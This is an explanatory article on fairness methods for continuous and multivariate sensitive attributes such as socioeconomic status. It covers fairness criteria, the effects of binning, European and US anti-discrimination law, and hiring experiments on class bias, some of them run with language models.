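# Fairness for continuous and multivariate sensitive attributes such as socioeconomic status

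## What do fairness methods built for two groups assume?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning and statistics that studies whether automated predictions treat people properly with respect to characteristics such as sex, race or age. Lenders use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, and employers to decide whom to interview. A characteristic on which these decisions should not improperly depend is called a *sensitive attribute*. Most fairness methods handle a sensitive attribute by comparing two groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants.

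Socioeconomic status (SES), a person's economic and social position, does not divide people into two groups. Researchers usually measure it through income, education, occupation, wealth or neighbourhood. Income and wealth are *continuous*, meaning that they vary by degree, and few people share exactly the same value. SES is also *multivariate*, because it has several components. Few fairness measures suit an attribute like this. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, tabulated twenty measures and noted that most work only for a single sensitive attribute, usually one with two values. Some measures in their table handle an attribute with several categories, but none handles a continuous one.

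### One lender, two groups

If a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves 350 from the first and 650 from the second, the approval rates are 35% and 65%. The *gap* between the rates is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and their *ratio* is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. The same gap can occur with different ratios. With approval rates of 5% and 35%, the gap is still 0.30 but the ratio is about 0.14, and with rates of 65% and 95%, the ratio is about 0.68.

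Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2013), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio of 0.54 is well below that threshold, but the rule concerns employment, so it is only an informal benchmark for loans. Its standing is now uncertain even in hiring. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The employment lawyer Christopher Patrick told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations and that courts still cite the guidelines. By October a proposal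 to rescind the guidelines was under review at the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

*Demographic parity* requires this lender to approve both groups at the same rate, so that the gap is zero and the ratio is one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two older objections to this criterion. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving applicants likely to repay in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that could perfectly predict who will repay would violate the criterion by approving exactly those applicants.

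To see the second objection in numbers, suppose that 250 of the first group's applicants would repay a loan and 750 of the second's. (These figures are invented, and starker than any real loan book.) A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, and its gap would be 0.50, which is worse than the 0.30 of the lender that makes mistakes. Here is one way in which the original lender could have reached its 35% and 65%:

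| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 250 | 750 |
| Approved among them | 200 (80%) | 600 (80%) |
| Applicants who would default | 750 | 250 |
| Approved among them | 150 (20%) | 50 (20%) |
| Approved in all | 350 (35%) | 650 (65%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 57% | 92% |

This lender violates demographic parity but satisfies *equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a replacement. Equalized odds requires the lender to approve the same share of would-be repayers in each group, and the same share of would-be defaulters. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on repayers. Both criteria depend on reliable outcome data, which lenders have only in part because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

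The last row of the table shows *calibration*, which concerns what a score or decision means once the lender has issued it. *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) explains that in credit scoring, applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.2 should default roughly 20% of the time, whichever group they belong to. The lender in the table fails an analogous test for decisions, since 57% of approved applicants from the first group repay, compared with 92% from the second. The table's figures are invented, but whenever the groups' default rates differ and prediction is imperfect, equalized odds and calibration generally cannot both hold, and demographic parity can conflict with either. Someone therefore has to choose a criterion before any method can enforce it.

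### Three places to intervene

Suppose the lender has chosen demographic parity and wants to close its gap. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the application form tends to fail because other variables, such as postcode, act as *proxies*, carrying information about the attribute that a model can pick up.

The lender can instead change the data before training a model. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard baseline that re-encodes each person's record to satisfy demographic parity while preserving as much of the original as possible. Any model the lender then trains on the new records has less information it can use to discriminate.

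A second option is to change what the model tries to achieve in training. An ordinary model minimizes a prediction loss, a number that grows with its errors. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, write the fair version in the usual form:

total = prediction loss + λ × unfairness

The added term is a *fairness penalty*, and its weight λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a fairer model. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.43 and 0.455, so training selects the first model. At λ = 1 they are 0.70 and 0.50, so it selects the second. The choice changes at λ = 0.2, where the two totals are equal.

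The penalty usually acts on predicted probabilities, because training works by small adjustments and a yes-or-no decision does not respond smoothly to them. Two groups can have the same average probability but differ in how many of their members clear the lender's cut-off. Medina-Olivares and colleagues therefore penalize the distance between the two groups' whole distributions of scores. They develop the method for a sensitive attribute with two values and note that it extends to several groups.

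The third option is to adjust the finished scores without changing the model. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 600, and half of the first group scores above 560 while half of the second scores above 640. If the lender replaces its single cut-off with 560 for the first group and 640 for the second, it approves 50% of each. The total number of loans stays at 1,000, but 150 people in the first group gain a loan and 150 in the second lose one. An applicant who scores 600 now gets a loan in the first group but not in the second, so the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides.

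Hardt and colleagues worked out how to set such group-specific cut-offs in general. Equal opportunity needs one cut-off per group. Equalized odds usually needs two per group, with a lottery for applicants who fall between them, because a single cut-off cannot in general match approval rates across groups for both repayers and defaulters. They also proved that if the original score is the best possible prediction, no other method that meets the criterion can do better than adjusting decisions this way after the score is computed.

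Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race in four categories. They imagined a lender that profits from a borrower only if the chance of repayment is above 82%, and compared its profit under each rule with the most it could earn with no fairness rule. With one cut-off for everybody, the lender earned 99.3% of that maximum, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts to make the differences between the rules easy to see. Such defaults are far more common than default on a particular new loan.

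### The same criteria without groups

None of the criteria needs groups for its definition. Write A for the sensitive attribute, Y for the true outcome, R for the score and Ŷ for the decision, and let ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of", so that knowing one quantity tells nothing about the other. A vertical bar means "among people with the same value of". Then:

- demographic parity: Ŷ ⊥ A
- equalized odds: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y
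- calibration: Y ⊥ A | R

The third line requires only that a score mean the same thing at every value of A. A fully calibrated score must also equal the actual probability of the outcome, so a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance.

In this form, A can be anything, including income. Hardt and colleagues said the same about equalized odds, but spent most of their paper on the two-valued case. Their reasons were that this case already contains the main conceptual and technical difficulties, and that eight numbers describe it completely, one for each combination of two groups, two outcomes and two decisions. A moderately large sample is enough to estimate all eight accurately, so they set sampling error aside. The second reason doesn't apply to SES, which makes the first doubtful too.

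The trouble is that independence defines a target and leaves open how to measure the distance from it. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the condition Ŷ ⊥ A boils down to one equation,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1),

where P stands for probability. The gap is simply the difference between the two sides, so it is zero exactly when independence holds. With income as the attribute there is an equation for every pair of incomes, and the lender's two approval rates give way to a curve. At an income of exactly $48,213 the lender may have one applicant, whose "approval rate" is either 0% or 100%. Measures of dependence that need no groups do exist, among them maximal correlation, the largest correlation obtainable between any transformation of one variable and any transformation of the other. The definition of independence does not say which of them to use, or how to estimate it from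 a finite sample.

### What counting takes for granted

In a two-group method, the analyst divides the number of approvals in each group by the group's size and compares the rates. This works under conditions that sex and race meet so routinely that papers seldom state them.

Fairness methods built for two groups assume, first, that the groups are few and that someone has already defined them. A lender that finds "male" or "female" on a form does not have to decide where one group ends and the other begins, so nobody can suspect it of drawing the line wherever the gap between them looks smallest.

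These methods also need many people in each group. With 1,000 applicants in each, the usual 95% margin of error on the lender's gap of 0.30 is about 0.04. With ten in each, it is about 0.42, so the analyst cannot be confident which group the lender favours.

These methods also assume that every person belongs to exactly one group, which Buyl and colleagues call "partition fairness". They relax this assumption by allowing partial membership, for instance when an analyst has only a probability that somebody is a woman. An attribute such as age poses a more basic problem because there is no second group to compare with, so they compare an average weighted by age with the overall average. The two averages are equal whenever age has no linear influence on the predictions, which Buyl and colleagues note is a weaker condition than independence.

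Finally, these methods don't use the order of the groups or the distances between them. This doesn't matter when comparing men and women, since swapping the labels leaves the gap unchanged, but it matters with three income groups. If approval rates from poorest to richest are 35%, 50% and 65%, the lender favours the better-off at every step. If they are 50%, 35% and 65%, the middle group does worst. The largest gap is 30 percentage points in both cases, and it stays the same whether the groups' incomes differ by a thousand dollars or by a million.

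### The data behind the experiments

Two datasets recur in experiments on continuous attributes, and both have limits that affect how far the results apply to lending or hiring. The first is Adult, which Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of test data, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person by 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding and colleagues traced the records to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that use them.

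Ding and colleagues also found that the $50,000 line distorts the results. In 1994 it stood at the 76th percentile of US incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost everyone in those two groups falls below it, so a model can do well by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard model was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, whereas disadvantaged groups usually get less accurate predictions. Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the data with actual incomes, moved the line between $6,000 and $70,000, and tried one repair from each of the three places to intervene. Demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more when the line was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000. A repair that reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult may therefore reduce it much more on other data.

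Another drawback of Adult for studying SES is that it records income only as the label to predict, and only as above or below a threshold. Researchers can use age as a continuous sensitive attribute, but not income. The dataset also contains no loan or job applications, so a high income stands in for a favourable decision.

Communities and Crime, the other dataset, has 1,994 rows and 128 attributes, drawn largely from the 1990 US census. The task is to predict the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents. The dataset is useful because its sensitive attributes really are continuous. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) uses 18 of them, mostly related to race, and explains that they are continuous because each row describes a community rather than a person. The sensitive attribute used most often is the percentage of residents who are Black.

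Researchers who wanted two groups have divided communities by racial makeup in incompatible ways. One study covered in the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) set the cut-off at a Black population share of 6%, while *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) sets it at 50%. A town with a share of 10% is above the first cut-off and below the second. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) instead groups communities by whether their figure for Black residents exceeds their figures for white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents. Some researchers also split the crime rate in two. With the cut-off in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 122 communities count as high-crime and 1,872 as low-crime, so a model that labels every community low-crime is right 93.9% of the time.

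The more serious limit is that each row of the data describes a community rather than a person. A community's value on the sensitive attribute is continuous because it averages over thousands of residents, whereas a person's income is itself continuous. An analyst who makes predictions independent of a community's racial make-up or average income learns nothing about how a lender's model would treat a poor and a rich resident of the same town.

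## What is socioeconomic status, and does the law protect it?

To test its model for bias by socioeconomic status (SES), a lender must first assign each applicant an SES value. Social scientists have several ways of doing this, which often give different results for the same person.

### Measuring one person's status

*Income* is the money a person or their household receives over a period, usually a year. The choice matters for someone like a surgeon's stay-at-home spouse, who has no income of their own but a high household income. *Wealth* is what a person owns minus what they owe, and it can be negative. *Education* usually means the highest qualification or the years of schooling. Researchers measure *occupation* by placing jobs on a scale based on typical pay, required schooling or prestige, so people without a job are hard to place. *Parental background*, such as the parents' education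 or occupation during the person's childhood, reflects the circumstances a person started from, which the other measures may miss.

The measures also change at different speeds. Parental background never changes, and education seldom does after early adulthood. Income tends to rise until middle age and fall at retirement, while wealth usually builds up slowly. A medical student and a retired bus driver can therefore have the same income this year but very different savings and prospects.

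Researchers who lack data on individuals often use data on their neighbourhoods instead. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) describe several area indices in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. The Area Deprivation Index ranks neighbourhoods by socioeconomic disadvantage, the Index of Concentration at the Extremes measures how sharply places are divided between privilege and deprivation, and the Child Opportunity Index rates local conditions for children's development. Every resident of an area gets the same value, even if one is a landlord and another is a tenant next door.

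### Two applicants, two indices

Suppose two people apply for a loan. Ana, 29, is a newly qualified doctor with student debt. Ben, 58, is a plumber who owns his house outright. The first four rows of the table give their percentile ranks in the population (invented for the example), and the last two rows average these ranks in different ways.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 70 | 60 |
| Education | 95 | 35 |
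| Occupation | 90 | 45 |
| Wealth | 10 | 80 |
| Index 1: income, education, occupation | 85 | 47 |
| Index 2: income, wealth | 40 | 70 |

Both indices are reasonable. Index 1 combines the three traditional components, and Index 2 measures economic resources, which a lender has good reason to care about. If the lender approves Ana and rejects Ben, the decision favours the higher-status applicant under Index 1 and the lower-status applicant under Index 2.

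If wealth is added to Index 1, somebody has to choose its weight, and that choice can change who ranks higher. If wealth counts for a share w of the index and the other components divide the rest equally, Ana scores 85 − 75w and Ben scores 46.7 + 33.3w. The two scores are equal when w is about 0.35, so Ana ranks higher if wealth counts for 30% of the index, and Ben ranks higher if it counts for 40%. The analyst cannot determine the right weight from the applicants' data.

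An average also treats its components as interchangeable. Ana's degree offsets her debt in the index, although she can't use it to pay next month's instalment. And the index hides which components affect the model's decisions. A model that marks down people without degrees can show the same gap along the index as one that marks down people without savings, but the lender would have to repair them differently. Tang and colleagues cite health research that likewise found no single SES index suitable for every purpose. Keeping the components separate avoids these problems but makes statistical estimates less precise, since few applicants share any given combination.

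### European law

European human-rights law lists some components of SES as protected grounds, but not SES itself. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights. Its list of grounds includes social origin, property and birth, and ends with "other status", which allows courts to recognize more. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists social origin, property and birth.

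Neither the Convention nor the Charter offers much help to a rejected loan applicant. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy and Papadopoulos, 2025) explains that the European Court of Human Rights hears claims against states, so the Convention applies to private companies at most indirectly. The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds member states only when they implement EU law. The EU directives that apply to private companies cover sex and racial or ethnic origin in both employment and services, but cover religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. The paper concludes that SES is not a protected ground under EU law.

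Poor applicants can still get some protection through the ban on *indirect discrimination*, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If a bank's minimum-income requirement excludes many more women than men, the bank has to show that the requirement is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A poor man excluded by the same requirement cannot make this claim.

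National law sometimes goes further. A comparative survey of 2019, which Roy and Papadopoulos summarize, found grounds related to SES in the anti-discrimination law of ten of the 27 member states:

| Ground | Member states |
|---|---|
| Social status or standing | Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia |
| Social origin | Belgium, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia |
| Wealth, property, financial or economic situation | Belgium, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia |
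| Economic vulnerability | France |
| Part-time employment | Hungary |

These terms refer to different components of socioeconomic status. Social origin is close to parental background, and property is close to wealth. The measurement problem is therefore also a legal one, because whether Ana or Ben counts as disadvantaged depends on the country.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use decision systems. It classifies as high-risk the systems that score individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and the systems that select job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures against those biases. A lender that uses a credit-scoring system must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. But the Act leaves the definition of discrimination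 to existing EU law, as Roy and Papadopoulos point out, and so has the same gap on SES. The rights assessment may be a better way to address SES, because it covers harm to any group that the system is likely to affect. The high-risk duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for credit and hiring to December 2027 at the latest.

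The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 does not list class as a protected characteristic. Section 1 instead creates a *socio-economic duty*, which requires public authorities taking strategic decisions to have due regard to reducing the inequalities of outcome that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021, and Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to bring it into force in England. The duty does not bind private lenders or employers, and individuals cannot sue for damages when an authority neglects it.

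### United States law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists grounds such as race, sex and age, but it comes closest to protecting SES where it forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from a public assistance programme. This protects the source of income but not its level. If one applicant earns $24,000 in wages and another receives $24,000 in benefits, the lender may not reject the second because the money is public assistance, but it may reject both because $24,000 is too little for the loan.

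The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is *disparate impact*, and the federal government has been withdrawing from it. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed to state that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 supports the same withdrawal in hiring. This matters for SES because a poor applicant who also belongs to a protected group could previously hope to challenge an income rule with a disparate-impact claim.

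In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its hiring algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). None of the claims concerns social class, which US employment law does not protect. Employers may therefore take class into account, and experiments suggest that some do.

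### Class signals in job applications

Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, sent fictitious applications for summer positions to 316 law-firm offices in 14 US cities. The applicants had equivalent qualifications, and the résumés signalled class through details such as hobbies, with sailing and classical music on one side and track and country music on the other. Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs* gives the share of each version that led to an invitation to interview:

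| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-class résumé | 16% | 4% |
| Lower-class résumé | 1% | 6% |

Each version went to about 79 offices, so these rates represent about 13, 3, 1 and 5 invitations. The higher-class man's advantage is large enough to be credible despite these small numbers, but the difference between the two women is about two invitations.

The researchers also surveyed 210 lawyers and interviewed 20 who were responsible for hiring. The interviewees thought that higher-class candidates of both sexes would fit in better with the firm's culture and clients. They also suspected that higher-class women would give up work for family, and assumed that lower-class women had law-school debts that would keep them committed. If this explanation is right, the effect of class depends on sex, and averaging over men and women hides part of that effect.

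Language models now do some of this screening, and researchers have begun to test them in the same way. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees with language-model agents. They kept the qualifications on real CVs fixed and varied other details, including hobbies that suggested high, middle or low status. The table shows how many percentage points more often the committees hired candidates with high-status hobbies than those with low-status ones.

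| Model | HR manager | Java developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-flash | −1.2 | +3.0 |

With about 2,000 CVs at each status level, a difference of up to two points could easily be chance. The larger differences go in both directions, so the results show no general preference for high status. These committees were also very lenient, whereas the law firms rejected nearly everyone. At the start of a follow-up test, the committees hired 93% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap between status levels.

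In the scores behind the hiring decisions, Gemini's committees rated candidates with high-status hobbies 0.13 to 0.20 points higher on average in all four jobs that Zhao and colleagues tested with it. An employer that interviewed only the top-scoring tenth might therefore see a larger class gap than these hire rates show, though the experiment did not test that. Some agents in the experiment took polo or sailing as a sign of discipline. Telling the agents to keep such cues apart from qualifications reduced other kinds of bias more than this one.

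Surnames can signal class too, but a language model can associate a surname with high status without scoring the person much differently. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. When they had to guess a person's schooling or university, seven models gave elite names a significantly higher probability of high status, by 7 to 62 percentage points. The models then scored profiles for hiring, academic selection, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for these surnames. For five models, the effect on scores was reliably within a tenth of a standard deviation, a range Abdullah X had set beforehand as too small to matter. Results for the other three were less precise but also showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

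That may depend on how much other evidence the model has. Each of Abdullah X's profiles contained four relevant facts about the candidate. By contrast, *Where Should I Study?* (2025) had models recommend universities to students of different economic classes. One model, Mistral, recommended universities whose average reputation was 41% lower for "low-class" profiles than for "high-class" ones. The models were giving advice rather than selecting candidates, but the result shows that class can strongly affect a model's output when other evidence constrains the answer less.

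All the hiring experiments reduce class to a few bundles of signals. Sailing suggests money, schooling, family and taste at once, so we can't tell from a callback gap which of them the employer reacted to. Comparing two résumés also tests only two levels of class. The law firms might have treated a middle-class man like the higher-class applicant, like the lower-class one, or differently from both. Zhao and colleagues did include a middle level, which had the highest hire rate in three of their eight combinations of model and job, although most of those differences were again small enough to be due to chance.

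### Socio-Economic Parity

Since the law mostly leaves SES out, an analyst who wants to include it has to write it into the fairness criterion. Roy and Papadopoulos propose to do this with *Socio-Economic Parity*. They start from a measure of privilege, W, and a threshold τ that separates a small privileged group from everyone else. If S is a protected attribute such as sex, and Ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision, the main condition is

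P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, W < τ) = P(Ŷ = 1) for every s.

Women and men below the threshold must each receive favourable decisions at the overall rate. People above the threshold then receive them at that rate too, because the overall rate is the average of the rates on the two sides. The condition therefore amounts to demographic parity between the privileged and the rest, and between women and men among the rest.

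Two more conditions account for effort. Both multiply the favourable decisions of high-effort people below the threshold by a weight of at least 1, which depends on a person's effort. The first requires their weighted rate to be no lower than the unweighted rate of low-effort people below the threshold. As written, this condition can hold even when high-effort people do worse. With a weight of 1.5, an approval rate of 24% counts as 36%, which passes against 30% for the low-effort group. The measure that Roy and Papadopoulos derive for training compares weighted refusal rates instead, and would count this case as a violation. The last condition concerns people who do not merit a favourable decision. Among them, the rate of favourable decisions for those above the threshold must not exceed the weighted rate for high-effort people below it.

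The experiment used the Adult dataset, with a prediction of high income as the favourable decision. People in the top 5% by capital gain counted as privileged, and those who worked longer hours than the average for their sex counted as high-effort. As a baseline, Roy and Papadopoulos trained a model to treat men and women equally within each occupation. It made favourable predictions for 90% of privileged men and 86% of privileged women, compared with 24% of other men and 22% of other women. The gap between privileged and other people was more than 60 points for each sex, much larger than the gap between men and women.

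They then trained a model on a stricter version of Socio-Economic Parity, which applies the conditions within each occupation. The rate for high-effort women below the threshold rose from 35% to 56%, while the overall rates stayed close, at 24% for women and 28% for men. But the model also wrongly predicted a high income for 47% of the women in that high-effort group who earned $50,000 or less. In lending, the equivalent error would be to approve nearly half of the people in a group who would later default.

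The choice of variables weakens the result further. A large capital gain is good evidence of a high income, so part of the 60-point gap may be accurate prediction rather than favouritism (whether a lender may legitimately use such evidence is a separate question). Hours worked are a doubtful measure of effort, since they also depend on health, childcare and the shifts an employer offers. In Hungary, where the law lists part-time employment as a protected ground, a lender that rewarded long hours could face a legal challenge. Roy and Papadopoulos present both variables as examples that users should replace to suit their own case, and acknowledge that they tested the idea on only one dataset.

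### Social determinants

Tang and colleagues argue that fairness research should go beyond sensitive attributes and measure *social determinants*, conditions such as school funding or pollution that people share because they live in the same place or depend on the same institution. A social determinant must describe a context rather than an individual, and social forces must largely explain why it differs between contexts. If it is an average over people, the boundaries of the area must not depend on those people's characteristics. A postcode is not a social determinant by this definition, but it can indicate some, such as the quality of local schools, which a government can improve, unlike the postcode itself.

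Their first piece of evidence compares the incomes of African American women across California census areas of at least 100,000 residents each. The median was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A fairness check by race and sex would treat all these women as one group. Some of the difference is built in, because the Area Deprivation Index is calculated partly from local incomes. The comparison shows that incomes vary widely within the group, but it can't show that the areas themselves made the women poorer.

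A second analysis bears more directly on fairness methods. Tang and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data and enforced demographic parity by race. In a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, the largest gap between racial groups fell from 13.0 to 1.2 percentage points. They then split the same predictions by deprivation:

| Deprivation of area | African American | White | Asian |
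|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.7% | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 64.2% | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| High | 54.5% | 56.6% | 45.5% |

In the most deprived areas the racial gap was still 11.1 points. Every racial group also received fewer favourable predictions as deprivation rose, which a check by race alone would miss. Giving the model the deprivation index as an input did not reliably reduce the racial gap in the most deprived areas, which grew to 17.6 points in the logistic regression but shrank from 9.4 to 4.8 in another type of model. The table gives no margins of error, and gaps tend to look larger in smaller subgroups by chance.

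Tang and colleagues also use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that a remedy aimed only at race can hurt poor people. A racial quota reserves places for minority applicants from rich and poor regions alike. A non-minority applicant from a poor region then competes with richer peers for the remaining places, and can face a higher standard than a minority applicant from a rich region. The argument depends on the assumption that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region. This rules out discrimination within a school, which they recognize as important but do not model.

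Both teams argue that parity by race or sex can hide economic disadvantage. Roy and Papadopoulos treat that disadvantage as a property of the individual, and use individual wealth and effort in training the decision-making model. Tang and colleagues instead treat it as a property of a person's context. They would use social determinants to audit outcomes across areas before attempting any repair, and would bar their use in decisions about individuals without a clear, documented justification.

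Tang and colleagues' categories are hard to apply to lending because an applicant's own income or wealth fits neither. It is not a social determinant, because it describes an individual, and it is not a sensitive attribute, because they reserve that term for intrinsic traits that law, ethics or social norms already recognize as needing protection. An audit by area would give Ana and Ben the same status if they lived on the same street. Socio-Economic Parity uses personal wealth, but its threshold at the top 5% puts a person at the 94th percentile in the same group as the poorest applicant.

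## What goes wrong when a continuous attribute is cut into groups?

The quickest way to apply a two-group method to a continuous attribute is *binning*, which means cutting the attribute into a few intervals and treating each interval as a group. Suppose the lender with approval rates of 35% and 65% did this by ranking its 2,000 applicants on an SES index and treating the lower half as the first group and the upper half as the second.

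Suppose also that the lender's approval rate rises steadily with status. Among applicants at SES percentile u, written as a number from 0 to 1, it approves a share of

0.2 + 0.6u.

It therefore approves 20% of the very poorest applicants, 50% of those at the median and 80% of the very richest. An analyst who uses two bins sees only the averages for the two halves, which are still 35% and 65%.

### The gap depends on the bins

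With k bins of equal size, the average applicant in the bottom bin is at percentile 1/(2k) and the average applicant in the top bin at 1 − 1/(2k). The gap between the two bins is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 1/k).

| Bins | Applicants per bin | Bottom bin approved | Top bin approved | Gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 35% | 65% | 0.30 | ±0.04 |
| 5 | 400 | 26% | 74% | 0.48 | ±0.06 |
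| 10 | 200 | 23% | 77% | 0.54 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 20 | 20.3% | 79.7% | 0.594 | ±0.25 |

The lender behaves the same way in every row, but the measured gap grows as the bins get narrower, approaching 0.60, the true difference between the two ends of the scale. A lender that wanted to look fair would therefore report two bins, while a critic would report ten to show a larger gap.

The position of the cut also matters, though in this example it affects only the ratio. Because the approval rate follows a straight line, any single cut gives a gap of 0.30. Separating the poorest tenth from everyone else gives approval rates of 23% and 53%, a ratio of 0.43. Separating the richest 5%, as in Roy and Papadopoulos's experiment, gives rates of 48.5% and 78.5%, a ratio of 0.62. If the approval rate followed a curve, the gap would change as well.

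A curved pattern can even hide the disparity completely. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants at the median and 20% at either extreme, with the rate changing steadily in between. The halves below and above the median both average 50%, so the gap between them is zero. With five bins, the rates are 32%, 56%, 74%, 56% and 32%, so comparing only the top and bottom bins still shows no gap. Public health researchers often compare the richest fifth of a population with the poorest. *An equity dashboard to monitor vaccination coverage* warns that this comparison ignores the three fifths in the middle and can conceal important differences.

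Public-health researchers often use the *slope index of inequality* instead. As *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door* explains, the analyst ranks the groups by their position in the social order, fits a straight line to their outcomes, and reports the difference between the line's two ends. For the original lender, the index is 0.60 with either two bins or ten, so it no longer depends on the number of bins. For the lender that favours the middle, the index is zero, because a straight line can't represent a pattern that rises and then falls.

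### Repairing the bins

Binning does more damage when the lender uses the bins to change its decisions. Suppose the original lender wants demographic parity between the two halves. It adds 15 percentage points to the approval rate of everyone below the median and subtracts 15 from the rate of everyone above it. Both halves now average 50%, so the lender reports no gap.

But approval still rises from 35% to 65% within each half, so the very poorest applicants remain 30 percentage points behind those just below the median. A two-group measure cannot detect this gap because it does not distinguish between applicants in the same half.

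The repair has also created a cliff at the median, where the approval rate falls from 65% to 35%:

| SES percentile | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.6% | 35.6% |
| 49th | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| 51st | 50.6% | 35.6% |
| 99th | 79.4% | 64.4% |

Before the repair, the lender treated applicants at the 49th and 51st percentiles almost identically. Now their chances differ by nearly 29 percentage points. The applicant at the 51st percentile has the same chance as one at the 1st, and a strong incentive to understate their income. The lender chose the median as the cutoff only because it divides the applicants evenly, which doesn't justify treating people on either side of it so differently.

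The repair has also changed the order of applicants. An applicant at the 49th percentile now has a better chance than everyone between the median and the 99th. Within each half, the lender still prefers the richer applicant. The policy favours poorer applicants only over people on the other side of the median, so an argument for favouring poorer applicants would not justify the whole policy. The repair did not prevent this because two-group methods ignore order.

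### Too few people in each bin

More bins would make both problems smaller. If the lender equalized ten bins instead of two, approval would rise by only 6 points within each bin, from 47% to 53%, and fall by 6 points at each of the nine boundaries. With a hundred bins, these changes would be very small.

The lender doesn't know its true approval curve, though, so it has to estimate the correction for each bin from the people in it. With 200 applicants in a bin, the margin of error on its approval rate is up to 7 points, so the error in the correction can be as large as the cliff the extra bins were supposed to remove. With 20 applicants, the margin is up to 22 points, and the correction would mostly add noise.

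Small bins also exaggerate unfairness when the analyst looks for the largest gap between any two bins. Suppose a fair lender approves each of 2,000 applicants with a probability of 50%, whatever their status. With two bins, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.02 between the highest and lowest approval rates. The average gap rises to about 0.11 with ten bins and about 0.55 with a hundred. Smoothing across applicants of similar status, which generalized demographic parity allows, reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

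A similar effect appears when researchers bin a model's predictions rather than the sensitive attribute. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) compared several methods using 20, 50 and 100 bins and found that measured unfairness rose with the number of bins. The ranking of the methods on each dataset did not change. This suggests that binned measures are more reliable for comparing models on the same bins than for stating how unfair any one model is.

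### Letting the data choose the cuts

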